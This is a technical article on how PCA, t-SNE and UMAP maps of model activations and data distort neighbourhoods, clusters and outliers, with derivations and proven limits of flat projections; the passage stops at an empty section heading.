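# How dimensionality reduction distorts neighbourhoods and variable relationships in visual explanations of machine-learning models

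## How two-dimensional maps of models are made and read

Dimensionality reduction replaces data that have many variables with data that have few, while keeping some chosen property of the original. If two variables remain, the result can be drawn as a scatter plot, also called a projection or a map. Researchers who study machine-learning models often draw these maps because the models take in and compute with lists of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and nobody can compare one list of 4,096 numbers with half a million others by eye.

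Three methods are especially common: principal component analysis (PCA), which dates from the early twentieth century, t-SNE, introduced in 2008, and UMAP, introduced in 2018. The two newer methods have become the usual first step in studying what a model has learned, as Draganov and Dohn (2024) argue in *Relating tSNE and UMAP to Classical Dimensionality Reduction*, citing about fifty examples. Two coordinates hold less information than a thousand, so a map can show a gap where the data have none, put dissimilar points side by side, or lose a variable the model relies on. A map with such distortions may look as convincing as an accurate one.

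### A plot of two language models

*Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, published in ICLR Blogposts, the blog track of a machine-learning conference, is a typical example. The post examines two language models, GPT-2 and LLaMa, running on passages from books published before 1919. Both models are stacks of blocks. Each block has an attention component, which carries information from one position in the text to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. For every token (a word or a piece of one), each component produces a list of numbers, its activation. The post maps the activations from the middle blocks of each model with PCA and again with UMAP, colouring attention activations blue and MLP activations red. Blue and red occupy different regions on all of these maps.

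People read several things off a picture like this, often without noticing that they are separate claims:

- that two dots side by side stand for similar activations;
- that the dots fall into clusters, here a blue one and a red one, and that these exist in the model as well as on the page;
- that a wide gap between two clusters means a bigger difference than a narrow gap;
- that a densely packed cluster varies less than a loose one;
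- that a dot far from all the others is an unusual case, an outlier;
- that position from left to right, or from bottom to top, measures something, so that one could put a name on the axis.

Part of reading a two-dimensional map happens before any reasoning starts. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025), a review by 21 specialists in dimensionality reduction, points out that people see things that lie close together as a group and take them to be alike.

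*A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (Cashman, Keller and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough idea of how often each reading appears in print. It examines how the text and captions of 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business interpret their plots. Of these papers, 65% compared several clusters, 48% gave a meaning to the axes or to whole regions of the map, 41% related the layout to a further variable shown by colour or symbol, and 32% described a single cluster. Far fewer discussed single points (13%), small sets of points (11%) or outliers (7%). None of the papers is from computer science, so the proportions may differ for plots of neural networks. The two most common readings both concern the large-scale layout of the map, which matters because t-SNE and UMAP are designed mainly to preserve small-scale structure.

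Unlike that count, *Revisiting Dimensionality Reduction Techniques for Visual Cluster Analysis* (2021) has a separate category for density. It drew four tasks from 51 papers on cluster analysis: finding the clusters, identifying which cluster a given point belongs to, finding the cluster nearest to a given one, and identifying the densest cluster.

### What the dots stand for

A dot can stand for quite different objects, and the same cluster means something different in each case.

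The simplest object to map is an input. An image of a handwritten digit from the MNIST collection has 28 × 28 pixels, so it is a point with 784 coordinates. A map of inputs shows the data, and reflects the model only if the colours show the model's predictions. A map of activations shows how a layer of the model represents the inputs. In one example, de Bodt and colleagues used a language model to turn 485,900 paragraphs of the Simple English Wikipedia into lists of 768 numbers each, and then mapped the lists.

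A third object is the attribution score, which estimates how much one variable contributed to the model's output for one input. Each input has one score per variable, and dots lie close together if, by these estimates, the variables contributed similarly to the model's outputs. Finally, decision maps colour the whole plane, including the space between the dots, by the class the model would assign there.

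It also helps to know how the data were processed before plotting. In the language-model example, PCA was first used to reduce the LLaMa activations from 4,096 numbers to 512. The first token of each passage was left out because its activations are so large that they would obscure differences among the rest. Each dot on the PCA maps is an average over many passages, taken at one layer and one position in the text. Averages separate more easily than individual activations, so those maps alone would be weak evidence that individual blue and red activations separate. The UMAP maps are better evidence because they show 500,000 single activations, placed by a projection fitted to a different 100,000.

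### PCA

A PCA map is like the shadow that a cloud of points casts on a flat sheet, turned so that the shadow spreads as widely as possible. PCA maps predate the computer graphics that made them popular. The earliest two-dimensional example that de Bodt and colleagues could find is from 1960 and shows the shell measurements of 48 turtles.

The computation starts from a table with $n$ rows, one per point, and $D$ columns, one per variable.

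1. Centring. Subtract from each column its mean, so that the cloud sits around the origin. Call the result $X$.
2. Covariance. Form the $D \times D$ matrix $S = X^\top X/(n-1)$. Its diagonal holds the variance of each variable. Every other entry holds the covariance of two variables, which is positive if they tend to rise together and zero if they are uncorrelated.
3. Eigenvectors. Find the directions $v$ of length 1 for which $Sv = \lambda v$. The number $\lambda$, the eigenvalue, is the variance of the data along $v$.
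4. Projection. Take the two directions with the largest eigenvalues, $v_1$ and $v_2$. A centred point $x$ goes to the position $(x \cdot v_1,\; x \cdot v_2)$ on the map.

The entries of $v_1$ are the variables' loadings on the first component, and those of $v_2$ are their loadings on the second. Some programs multiply each loading by the $\sqrt{\lambda}$ of its component. A loading near zero means the variable hardly affects position along that axis. The explained variance of the map is $(\lambda_1 + \lambda_2)$ divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues.

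For example, three variables A, B and C might have variances of 1, 1 and 0.5, with a covariance of 0.8 between A and B and no correlation between C and either of them. The eigenvalues are then 1.8, 0.5 and 0.2. The first component has loadings of about 0.71 on A, 0.71 on B and 0 on C, so it measures the sum of A and B. The second component is C alone. Together they explain 2.3/2.5, or 92%, of the variance. The remaining 8% is variance in the difference between A and B, which the map leaves out. Two points with the same sum and the same C therefore appear at the same spot, however much they differ in A minus B.

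In real data, the first two components often explain far less than 92% of the variance. In the examples of de Bodt and colleagues, they explain 49.1% for a set of mouse brain cells, 6.6% for the Wikipedia paragraphs and 5.8% for a set of human genomes.

PCA is the linear projection to two dimensions that keeps the most variance. Total variance is proportional to the sum of the squared distances between all pairs of points, so PCA also keeps as much of that sum as possible. Squaring gives long distances the most weight, so PCA mainly keeps dissimilar points far apart, and the arrangement of close neighbours has little influence on the result.

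PCA is the only one of the three methods whose axes have a meaning of their own, which can be read from the loadings. One biology paper in Cashman and colleagues' sample interprets its map this way, using a plot of loadings for the first four components. The meaning depends on the variables' units, though. Expressing one length in millimetres instead of metres multiplies its variance by a million, and the first component will then probably consist almost entirely of that length. Analysts often rescale each variable to variance 1 for this reason.

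Most software skips the covariance matrix and decomposes the centred table directly, as $X = U \Sigma V^\top$ (the singular value decomposition), which is how Draganov and Dohn describe PCA. The columns of $V$ are the same directions as before, and the first two columns of $U\Sigma$ are the map positions. The language-model maps were made without centring, to keep the origin in place. The method then maximises squared distance from the origin, so the first direction tends to point towards the middle of the cloud instead of along its greatest spread.

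### t-SNE

t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) has the narrower aim of giving every point the same neighbours on the map as in the data. The method, introduced in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (van der Maaten and Hinton, 2008), turns distances into probabilities, both in the data and on the map, and then moves the map points until the two sets of probabilities match as closely as possible.

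In the data, they centre a Gaussian bell curve on each point $x_i$ and give every other point $x_j$ an affinity in proportion to the height of the curve there:

$$p_{j\mid i} = \frac{\exp(-\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k \neq i}\exp(-\lVert x_i - x_k\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}$$

For a given $i$ these affinities add up to 1. The width $\sigma_i$ differs from point to point, and the user controls it through a single setting, the perplexity. Perplexity is $2^{H}$, where $H = -\sum_j p_{j\mid i}\log_2 p_{j\mid i}$ is the entropy of the affinities around point $i$. If a point spreads its affinity evenly over 30 others, $H$ is $\log_2 30$ and the perplexity is 30, so the setting can be read as an effective number of neighbours. Typical settings lie between 5 and 50. For each point, the program searches for the width that gives the chosen perplexity. This width is small in crowded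 regions and large in sparse ones, so the distance that counts as near varies across the data.

The next step makes the affinities symmetric, with $p_{ij} = (p_{j\mid i} + p_{i\mid j})/2n$. This gives every point a total affinity of more than $1/2n$. Without it, the affinities of an outlier, which is far from every other point, could all be so small that its place on the map would hardly affect the result.

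On the map, the affinities come from a different curve, the Student t-distribution with one degree of freedom:

$$q_{ij} = \frac{(1+\lVert y_i - y_j\rVert^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\neq l}(1+\lVert y_k - y_l\rVert^2)^{-1}}$$

Here $y_i$ is the map position of point $i$. The second curve addresses what van der Maaten and Hinton call the crowding problem. Doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by 1,024 in ten dimensions but only by 4 in the plane. A point in ten-dimensional data can therefore have many more points at a moderate distance from it than a flat map has room for. An earlier version of the method used a Gaussian on the map too, and the weak pulls of the many moderately distant points added up and drew the whole map towards its centre.

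The Student curve falls off much more slowly than the Gaussian. This makes room in the map by moving moderately distant pairs much farther apart while leaving close pairs almost where they were. If we ignore the denominators, a pair whose affinity would put it 0.5 units apart under the Gaussian $\exp(-d^2)$ ends up 0.53 units apart under the Student curve, and a pair that would be 3 units apart ends up about 90 units apart.

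The mismatch between the two sets of affinities is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$C = \sum_{i \neq j} p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}},$$

and it treats the two possible mistakes unequally. If two points are close in the data and far apart on the map, $p_{ij}$ is large and $q_{ij}$ small, and the pair adds a large term. If two points are far apart in the data and close on the map, $p_{ij}$ is nearly zero and so is the term. The only price is indirect: the $q_{ij}$ have to add up to 1, so affinity that goes to this pair is missing elsewhere.

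To lower $C$, the program moves every map point a small step against the gradient,

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial y_i} = 4\sum_{j}(p_{ij}-q_{ij})\,(1+\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2)^{-1}\,(y_i-y_j).$$

Van der Maaten and Hinton describe this kind of gradient as a set of springs. The spring between two points pulls them together when $p_{ij}$ exceeds $q_{ij}$, because they are then too far apart on the map, and pushes them apart when $q_{ij}$ is larger. If the bracket is split, the $p_{ij}$ part is an attraction that is appreciable only between neighbours in the data, and the $q_{ij}$ part is a repulsion between all pairs.

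In their experiments, van der Maaten and Hinton placed the points at random in a small area and ran the optimization for 1,000 steps. For the first 50 steps, they multiplied all the $p_{ij}$ by 4, a technique called early exaggeration. This pulls each cluster tightly together and leaves empty space between clusters, so they can move past one another into a better arrangement. The objective has many local minima, so a different starting position can lead to a different map.

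The map separated the ten classes of handwritten digits almost perfectly. The class labels were used only to colour the dots, so the agreement between colour and cluster is evidence that the map preserved some of the data's structure. In a variant that used all 60,000 training digits to compute the affinities of 6,000, labelling each digit by its nearest neighbour had an error rate of 5.75% on the original 784 pixels and 5.13% on the two map coordinates.

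### UMAP

UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) belongs to the same family, though its inventors derived it from topology. McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*, assume that the data lie on a curved surface, a manifold, and cover it evenly. They grant that real data are seldom spread so evenly, so they rescale distances around each point until the assumption roughly holds. In practice, the method builds a weighted graph of neighbours and then lays it out in two dimensions.

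To build the graph, the program finds the $k$ nearest neighbours of each point, where the user chooses $k$. Let $\rho_i$ be the distance from point $i$ to its nearest neighbour. The edge from $i$ to a neighbour $j$ gets the weight

$$w_{i\to j} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\max(0,\; d(x_i,x_j)-\rho_i)}{\sigma_i}\right),$$

with $\sigma_i$ chosen so that the weights around $i$ add up to $\log_2 k$. For $k = 15$ that is about 3.9, in a dense region and a sparse one alike. Because of the subtraction, the nearest neighbour always gets a weight of exactly 1. Even a point that is remote from everything has one tie at full strength.

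UMAP measures distance differently for each point, so the weight from point $i$ to point $j$ may differ from the weight from $j$ to $i$. It combines the two weights as $w_{ij} = w_{i\to j} + w_{j\to i} - w_{i\to j}\,w_{j\to i}$. Weights of 0.6 and 0.3 give 0.72, which is the probability that at least one of two independent events with those probabilities occurs.

On the map, the similarity of two points at distance $d$ follows the curve $\varphi = 1/(1 + a\,d^{2b})$. The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on a setting named min-dist, which controls how closely dots may pack. The program chooses them by fitting the curve to a function that equals 1 up to min-dist and decays exponentially beyond it. With $a = b = 1$, the curve is the one in the numerator of the t-SNE formula. McInnes and colleagues call min-dist "an essentially aesthetic parameter", which is a reason for caution when comparing the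 density of two clusters on a UMAP map. The choice of $k$ affects more than appearance. A small value shows fine structure but tends to break the data into pieces, while a large one shows the broad layout but loses detail.

The stated objective is a cross-entropy, summed over all pairs. Leaving out a constant, it is

$$-\sum_{i,j}\Big[\,w_{ij}\log\varphi_{ij} + (1-w_{ij})\log(1-\varphi_{ij})\,\Big].$$

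The first term shrinks when points that share an edge move together, and the second when points without an edge move apart. Differentiating the curve gives the two forces, which act along the line between the points:

$$\text{attraction: } w_{ij}\,\frac{2ab\,d^{2(b-1)}}{1+a\,d^{2b}} \qquad\quad \text{repulsion: } (1-w_{ij})\,\frac{2b}{d^2\,(1+a\,d^{2b})}$$

(each multiplied by the vector from one point to the other).

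Working through every pair of points is too slow for large data, so the program samples pairs. It starts from a layout computed from the graph, then goes through the edges repeatedly. On each pass, it selects each edge with a probability equal to its weight and pulls the two end points of each selected edge together. After each pull, it pushes one of the end points away from a few randomly chosen points, a step called negative sampling.

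Negative sampling is a shortcut that changes what the program optimises. According to *From t-SNE to UMAP with contrastive learning* (2022), it reduces the repulsion to about $m\log(k)/n$ of its stated strength, where $m$ is the number of random points per pull and $n$ is the size of the data set. For 70,000 points with $k = 15$ and $m = 5$, that is two or three parts in ten thousand. *Attraction-Repulsion Spectrum in Neighbor Embeddings* (2020) tested the idea with a version of UMAP that has adjustable repulsion and no negative sampling. Using samples of 10,000 to 70,000 handwritten digits, it estimated how much repulsion ordinary UMAP really applies by looking for the strength at which both versions produced maps of the same size.

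This affects the graded weights most. *On UMAP's true loss function* (2021) calculates the similarities at which the forces balance and finds that they are near 1 for pairs that share an edge and 0 for the rest. With the figures above, edges of weight 0.1 and 0.9 both have target similarities above 0.99. In practice, then, UMAP is optimised mainly to preserve which points are neighbours, and much less how close those neighbours are. The loss of repulsion is not simply a defect, since the stated objective, taken literally, pushes the points apart too strongly.

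UMAP has stronger attraction between points than t-SNE, and de Bodt and colleagues attribute its more compact clusters to this. Otherwise, both kinds of map are read the same way. In both methods, a map's score depends only on the distances between its points, so rotating or mirroring the map does not change the score. The horizontal and vertical axes therefore have no meaning, and de Bodt and colleagues advise omitting labels such as "t-SNE 1".

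### Correlation and interaction

If the dots are inputs, PCA, t-SNE and UMAP do not use the model's output. PCA uses covariances, while t-SNE and UMAP use distances, and both are properties of the data. It is therefore important to distinguish two relationships between variables that people conflate in everyday speech.

Two variables are correlated in the data if high values of one tend to occur with high (or with low) values of the other. They interact in the model if the effect of one on the model's output depends on the value of the other.

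Suppose a hospital assigns two drugs by separate coin tosses, so that taking one is uncorrelated with taking the other. A model predicts a side effect, and its output $f$ is 1 for patients who take both drugs and 0 for everyone else. The first drug then changes the prediction only for patients who also take the second. The quantity $f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0)$ measures this interaction, and is 0 when the effects add up and 1 here. In contrast, a person's height in centimetres correlates perfectly with the same height in inches, but a model that adds the two has no interaction.

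In the hospital's data the two drugs have equal variance and no covariance, so PCA does not favour any direction in their plane, and the covariance matrix does not show that the model uses the two drugs jointly. In maps of activations or attribution scores, however, an interaction may affect where the dots lie, because the mapped values already depend on the model's computation.

### False and missing neighbours

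A point on the map can have false neighbours, which are close to it on the map but not in the data, and missing neighbours, which are close to it in the data but not on the map. We can count both by choosing a number $k$ and comparing the point's $k$ nearest neighbours in the data with its $k$ nearest on the map. False neighbours appear only in the map list, and missing neighbours only in the data list. The two counts are equal because both lists have length $k$.

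PCA and t-SNE produce false and missing neighbours in different ways. PCA's projection can shorten the distance between two points but never lengthen it, so it creates false neighbours directly, like the points above that differed only in A minus B. True neighbours go missing when these false ones displace them from a point's list of nearest neighbours. The t-SNE objective penalises a map heavily for separating true neighbours but only lightly for placing distant points close together, though van der Maaten and Hinton do not use the terms "missing" and "false".

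The language-model maps contain a false neighbour. In some runs of UMAP on the LLaMa activations, a few dots landed far from the main cloud. One came from the MLP of block 20, at the full stop after the heading of a recipe for Russian pancakes. Another 137 came from the attention component of block 19, in a different text, and 134 of those belonged to the vertical-bar character. The full stop and the vertical bars almost coincide on the map. Their similarity in the original activations can be measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. It was around 0.9 between vertical bars, but about 0.08 between the full stop and one of the bars. That bar has over a hundred closer neighbours in the data, so the full stop should not appear next to it. ICLR Blogposts reports this for one pair on one map, which shows that the error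 occurs but not how common it is. The division into blue and red appeared in every run.

Local fidelity, measured by counting errors over a whole map, is how well the map keeps each point's nearest neighbours. Global fidelity is how well it keeps the large-scale arrangement, including which clusters lie near each other and how far apart they are. De Bodt and colleagues score local fidelity by the share of each point's ten nearest neighbours that the map preserves, and global fidelity by the correlation between distances in the data and distances on the map. A map can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, if a map draws each of ten tight, well-separated clusters perfectly, and the clusters are then shuffled around the page but kept apart, every point still has the right neighbours. However, the distances between clusters, which readers compare more than anything else, become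 arbitrary.

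## What has been proved about the limits of flat maps

Mathematicians have proved that, under certain conditions, clusters in the data will appear on a t-SNE map. They have also proved that certain facts about the data cannot be recovered from the map. More general results apply to every method that draws data on a plane.

### When t-SNE is sure to show clusters

The guarantees concern early exaggeration, the opening phase in which the program multiplies all attractions. Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, proved that in this phase each cluster of the data contracts exponentially fast on the map, until its diameter is at most

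$$c\,h\,\Big(\beta\!\!\sum_{j\text{ in other clusters}}\!\! p_{ij}+\frac1n\Big),$$

where $c$ is a constant, $h$ the step size and $\beta$ the exaggeration factor. The less affinity a cluster's points have with other clusters, the smaller the blob. The proof assumes that any two points in a cluster $K$ have an affinity of at least $1/(10\,n\,|K|)$. A point's affinities add up to roughly $1/n$, so this is a tenth of what each pair would get if the point shared its affinity evenly over its cluster.

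Two clusters could still contract onto the same spot. Linderman and Steinerberger thought this extremely unlikely from a random start but did not rule it out. Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018) ruled it out in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization* by tracking the clusters' centres from step to step and proving that they stay apart while the clusters shrink. On the resulting map, any two points in the same cluster are at most half as far from each other as either is from any point outside it.

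Their theorem needs clusters that are roughly spherical and well separated. For some number $\gamma$, each cluster must have a typical squared distance $b$ such that

- no two of its points have a squared distance below $b/(1+\gamma)$;
- each of its points has at least 51% of the cluster within a squared distance of $b$;
- squared distances to points in other clusters are at least $(1+\gamma\log n)$ times $b$, taking the larger $b$ of the two clusters.

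With $\gamma = 0.1$ and 10,000 points, the last condition requires squared distances between clusters to be at least $1.92\,b$. Very small clusters are also excluded.

These conditions allow clusters whose centres are close together relative to the clusters' size. In a Gaussian cloud with $d$ variables of variance 1, most points lie about $\sqrt d$ from the centre. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the theorem covers mixtures of such clouds with centres only about $d^{1/4}$ apart. For 10,000 variables, $\sqrt d$ is 100 and $d^{1/4}$ is 10.

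Real data seldom meet the conditions. Yang, Chen and Corander (2021), in *t-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*, checked them on data with known clusters. In an artificial set of two half-moons, 92% of the pairs within clusters fell below the minimum affinity that Linderman and Steinerberger require, as did 23% and 48% in two standard benchmarks. The requirement also failed on a sample of the handwritten digits that Linderman and Steinerberger had used as their real-life example. Such failures are to be expected, because at a perplexity of 30 a point in a cluster of a thousand has almost no affinity with most other points in the cluster. The separation condition of Arora and colleagues failed on all seven data sets tested, for every $\gamma$ tried.

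A map can succeed where the theorem does not apply, and t-SNE separates handwritten digits well. But Yang and colleagues found five data sets on which it showed no major clusters, although the affinities formed clear blocks when sorted by cluster. On three of these sets, they tried other perplexities and two other optimisation programs, but the maps still showed no major clusters. The other programs usually reached a better t-SNE score, whereas a different method showed the clusters clearly despite a worse score. The problem therefore seems to be t-SNE's objective, if the cluster labels, which Yang and colleagues assigned by hand, are right.

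### The same map from strong and weak clusters

The guarantees let us infer properties of the map from properties of the data, but a reader has only the map and wants to know about the data. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) showed that how strongly the data are clustered cannot be inferred from a t-SNE map. The proof relies chiefly on the fact that adding the same constant $C$ to every squared distance leaves the t-SNE affinities unchanged.

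Write $d_{ij}$ for the distance between points $i$ and $j$ in the data. After the addition, the affinity of $i$ for $j$ is

$$\frac{e^{-(d_{ij}^2+C)/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k\neq i}e^{-(d_{ik}^2+C)/2\sigma_i^2}}
=\frac{e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}\;e^{-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}\sum_{k\neq i}e^{-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}
=\frac{e^{-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k\neq i}e^{-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}.$$

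The factor containing $C$ cancels for every width $\sigma_i$, so the search for the width that gives the chosen perplexity ends at the same value for both data sets. Every possible map therefore has the same score for both, and a program that starts from the same positions takes the same steps.

For example, suppose $\sigma_i = 1$ and a point has two neighbours at squared distances of 1 and 4. Its affinity for the nearer neighbour is $e^{1.5} \approx 4.48$ times its affinity for the farther one. The ratio is the same if the squared distances are 101 and 104, even though the second neighbour is then only about 1.5% farther away than the first, rather than twice as far.

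Points with the enlarged distances always exist. One way to construct them is to add one new coordinate for each point, equal to $\sqrt{C/2}$ for that point and 0 for all the others. Any two points then differ in two of the new coordinates, which adds $C/2 + C/2 = C$ to their squared distance. Independent noise in many variables has nearly the same effect, so the property can be useful because it helps t-SNE find clusters underneath such noise, as Bergam and colleagues acknowledge.

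Multiplying all distances by a constant has no effect on the map either, because the widths grow in proportion. By shrinking a data set and then adding a constant, one can bring it as close as one likes to a regular simplex, in which all points are equally far from one another. Verma, in *Perils of Using t-SNE (and friends)*, a set of talk slides, gives the example of three distances of 5, 10 and 10. Adding 10,000 to each and dividing by 10,000 gives 1.0005, 1.001 and 1.001. (The proof requires these to be squared distances.)

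The theorem uses the silhouette score to measure clustering. For each point, let $a$ be its mean distance to the rest of its own cluster and $b$ its mean distance to the nearest other cluster. The point's score is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, and the data set's score is the average over all points. It is close to 1 for tight, distant clusters and close to 0 if the clusters hardly differ. For any data set divided into clusters, and any $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, there is another data set with $\varepsilon$ times the silhouette score and exactly the same possible t-SNE results (stationary maps, where the gradient is zero) at every perplexity.

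Bergam and colleagues built such an impostor for PBMC3k, a set of 2,638 cells, each described by 50 numbers. They rescaled the squared distances between cells so that the largest was a small number $\varepsilon$, added 1 to each, and computed coordinates that have these distances, so all squared distances in the impostor are between 1 and $1+\varepsilon$. The t-SNE maps of the original data and the impostor are hard to tell apart, but a table of the distances shows much weaker clusters in the impostor.

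The impostor keeps the order of the distances, so every point has the same nearest neighbours. The theorem is therefore about how strong clusters are, and does not show that t-SNE creates clusters that are absent from the data. Knowing the number of variables helps rule out an impostor, because the distances between 2,638 points in 50 dimensions cannot all be within 1% of equal. Many analysts also reduce their data with PCA before running t-SNE, which breaks the exact equality between the two maps. In tests on two Gaussian clouds, however, inputs with very different silhouette scores still produced similar maps.

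Data with many variables can be close to a simplex without being designed that way. Take two Gaussian clouds with 10,000 variables of variance 1 and centres 40 units apart. Typical distances are about 141 within a cloud and 147 between clouds, which gives a silhouette score of about 0.04. Arora and colleagues' guarantee is about clusters of this kind, whose centres are much closer together than the clouds are wide. Whether a map with two separate islands is misleading here depends on what the reader means by a cluster. The clouds are two distinguishable groups, but members of the same group are almost as far apart as members of different groups.

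### Small changes, added points and outliers

The same property makes t-SNE unstable near a simplex, where all points are equally far apart. Bergam and colleagues proved that, for any two maps t-SNE can produce for $n$ points and any percentage above zero, there are two data sets whose squared distances differ by at most that percentage, such that the first map is stationary for one and the second map for the other. The proof moves the original input for each map so close to a simplex that the two inputs become almost identical. In a demonstration with 200 points, changing equal distances by at most 1% produced strikingly different maps, and UMAP was just as unstable on the same data.

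This result is weaker in one respect than the one about silhouette scores, because the program may never arrive at a given stationary map, whereas the impostor data have the same overall objective as the original data. It also does not imply that data with large contrasts in distance are equally unstable.

A single added point can change the map. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two Gaussian clouds in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed two clusters. When they added one point at the mean of the data, the clusters disappeared from the t-SNE map but not from the PCA map. If the variances are 1 and the centres are close together, the squared distance between two original points is about 4,000, but the squared distance from an original point to the mean is only about 2,000. The added point is therefore the nearest neighbour of almost every other point and takes up much of their affinity.

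The corresponding theorem covers only a perplexity of 1, at which all of a point's affinity goes to its nearest neighbour. In that case, after one point is added, a data set with a silhouette score of 0.42 has the same t-SNE objective as one with a score of 0. At ordinary perplexities the evidence is experimental. In a map of 2,225 BBC news articles, represented by a language model's activations, adding 220 specially constructed points halved the silhouette score. An adversary would have to construct such points, but an analyst who plots the average of the data as a reference point does something similar by accident. Adding a single point affected UMAP less, though adding several could still change the shape of its clusters.

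t-SNE hides outliers. Bergam and colleagues measure an outlier by the width of the empty gap between it and all other points, divided by the diameter of those other points or by 1, whichever is larger. In a large data set, this number cannot exceed about 3.27 on any stationary t-SNE map, however remote the point is in the data. This is because t-SNE gives every point a total affinity of at least $1/2n$ in the data. If a point moves far away on the map, its total affinity there falls below $1/2n$, so attraction outweighs repulsion and pulls it back.

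The theorem alone is a weak restriction, because a point three diameters away from the rest would still be obvious. The effect was far stronger in the experiments, where the number rarely exceeded 0.2. One experiment used 5,050 records of financial transactions, 50 of them fraudulent. PCA kept most of the frauds apart from the other records, while t-SNE mixed them in. UMAP also hid outliers, but it tended to place them deep inside clusters, whereas t-SNE left them at the edge.

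### Neighbours that no flat map can keep

A better method than t-SNE might avoid some of these problems. Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, studied what any method could achieve. They start from a graph that joins each point to its neighbours. A map $\alpha$-preserves the graph if there is a radius $r$ such that

$$\text{neighbours are closer than } r, \qquad \text{non-neighbours are at least } \alpha r \text{ apart.}$$

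At $\alpha = 1$, a reader could recover the graph by joining all pairs of dots closer than $r$. Smaller values allow some non-neighbours to be closer together than some neighbours, and larger values require a gap between the distances for neighbours and those for non-neighbours. Values of 2 or more are impossible unless the graph consists of separate groups in which all points are neighbours of each other.

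The bounds use the doubling dimension, the smallest whole number $D$ such that $2^D$ balls of half the radius can always cover a ball. By this count, the plane has dimension 3. For at least 82 points and $\alpha$ between 0 and 2, all but a fraction $2^{-n/5}$ of all graphs need a dimension of at least

$$\frac{\log_2 n-2}{2\log_2(8/\alpha)}.$$

At $\alpha = 1$ the formula gives $(\log_2 n - 2)/6$, which reaches 3 only at 1,048,576 points. It therefore does not rule out a flat map of 10,000 points.

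The formula is weak because it covers every metric space, meaning every consistent way of assigning distances. The bounds are much higher for normed spaces, which include the ordinary plane and its higher-dimensional versions. The table gives Snoeck and colleagues' bounds for 10,000 points.

| Graphs | Space | $\alpha$ | Minimum dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all | any metric space | 1 | 1.9 |
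| Nearly all | Euclidean, $n/15 - 1/4$ | 1 | 666 |
| Nearly all | any normed space, $n/(3\log_2\frac{16}{\alpha-1})$ | 1.5 | 667 |
| Nearly all with 16 neighbours per point | any metric space | 1 | 1.6 |

The Euclidean bound comes from counting. There are $2^{4950}$ graphs on 100 labelled points, because each of the 4,950 pairs is either joined or not. An arrangement of 100 points in the plane has only 200 coordinates. By a theorem about polynomials, such arrangements can produce at most about $2^{1814}$ different graphs, so almost all graphs on 100 points are impossible to draw exactly.

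A packing argument shows the problem more directly. In nearly all large graphs, any two points are neighbours or have a neighbour in common, so at $\alpha = 1$ the whole map must fit into a square of side $2r$. Nine smaller squares of side $r/\sqrt2$ cover it. Two points in the same small square are closer than $r$ and must be neighbours, so nine groups of mutual neighbours would have to contain all the points. In nearly all graphs on 10,000 points, no such group has more than 200 members, so nine groups can contain at most 1,800 of the 10,000 points.

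### Whether real data resemble typical graphs

"Nearly all graphs" means graphs in which a coin toss decides whether each pair of points is joined. With 10,000 points, each point then has about 5,000 neighbours, and two neighbours of the same point are no more likely to be joined than any other pair. Neighbour graphs of real data differ greatly because they usually join each point to only a few others, which are often close to each other too.

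Suppose the data have $n$ points and $D$ variables, and we join all pairs of points closer than some fixed radius. The data are then a perfect arrangement of this graph in $D$ dimensions. If $D$ is less than $n/15 - 1/4$, the graph must belong to the tiny fraction that the Euclidean theorem leaves out. The 500,000 LLaMa activations on the UMAP maps described earlier have 4,096 numbers each, and would need more than 33,000 for their graph to be typical in the theorem's sense. The theorem is about almost all graphs, although Verma's slides state that any method must fail on "almost all datasets".

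Snoeck and colleagues also studied graphs that look more like data, in which every point has the same small number $k$ of neighbours. The required dimension still grows with $n$, roughly as $\log n/\log\log n$, but a number of Euclidean dimensions proportional to $k^2\log n$ is always enough. This is far fewer than graphs in general need.

For clustered data, they join two points with probability $p$ if they are in the same cluster and $q$ if they are not. With $k$ clusters of equal size, the required dimension is very probably at least

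$$\frac{(1-\xi)\log n+\xi\log(k/2)}{\log(8/\alpha)},\qquad \xi=p+q-pq.$$

(This is the $\xi$ used in the proof; the printed theorem has $p - q + pq$.) For ten clusters, $p = 0.9$, $q = 0.1$, $\alpha = 1$ and 10,000 points, the bound is about 1.1, so it does not rule out a two-dimensional map. As $p$ approaches 1, the bound depends on the number of clusters but no longer on the number of points. Strong clusters therefore remove much of the difficulty if the map need not show a gap between neighbours and non-neighbours. If it must show a gap, with $\alpha = 1.5$, the bound is 3.3 even for $p = 1$, which rules out a two-dimensional map. But $q = 0.1$ gives each point about 900 neighbours in other clusters, many more neighbours than a point has in a typical neighbour graph.

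Given this objection, we cannot claim that these theorems cover most real data, but the packing argument works for any particular graph. In the plane, at $\alpha = 1$, a point can have at most five neighbours that are not neighbours of each other. If there were six, two of them would be within 60 degrees of each other as seen from the point, and therefore closer together than $r$. The Gaussian clouds with an added mean exceed this limit. With a radius between the two typical distances, the mean has about 400 neighbours, hardly any of which are neighbours of each other. No method can draw these neighbourhoods correctly on a plane, so the distortion there is not due to t-SNE alone.

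Preservation also requires every pair to be placed correctly. Snoeck and colleagues leave open what share of the neighbourhoods a flat map could keep, and how well it could keep them for data on a smooth curved surface.

### The objective that UMAP really optimises

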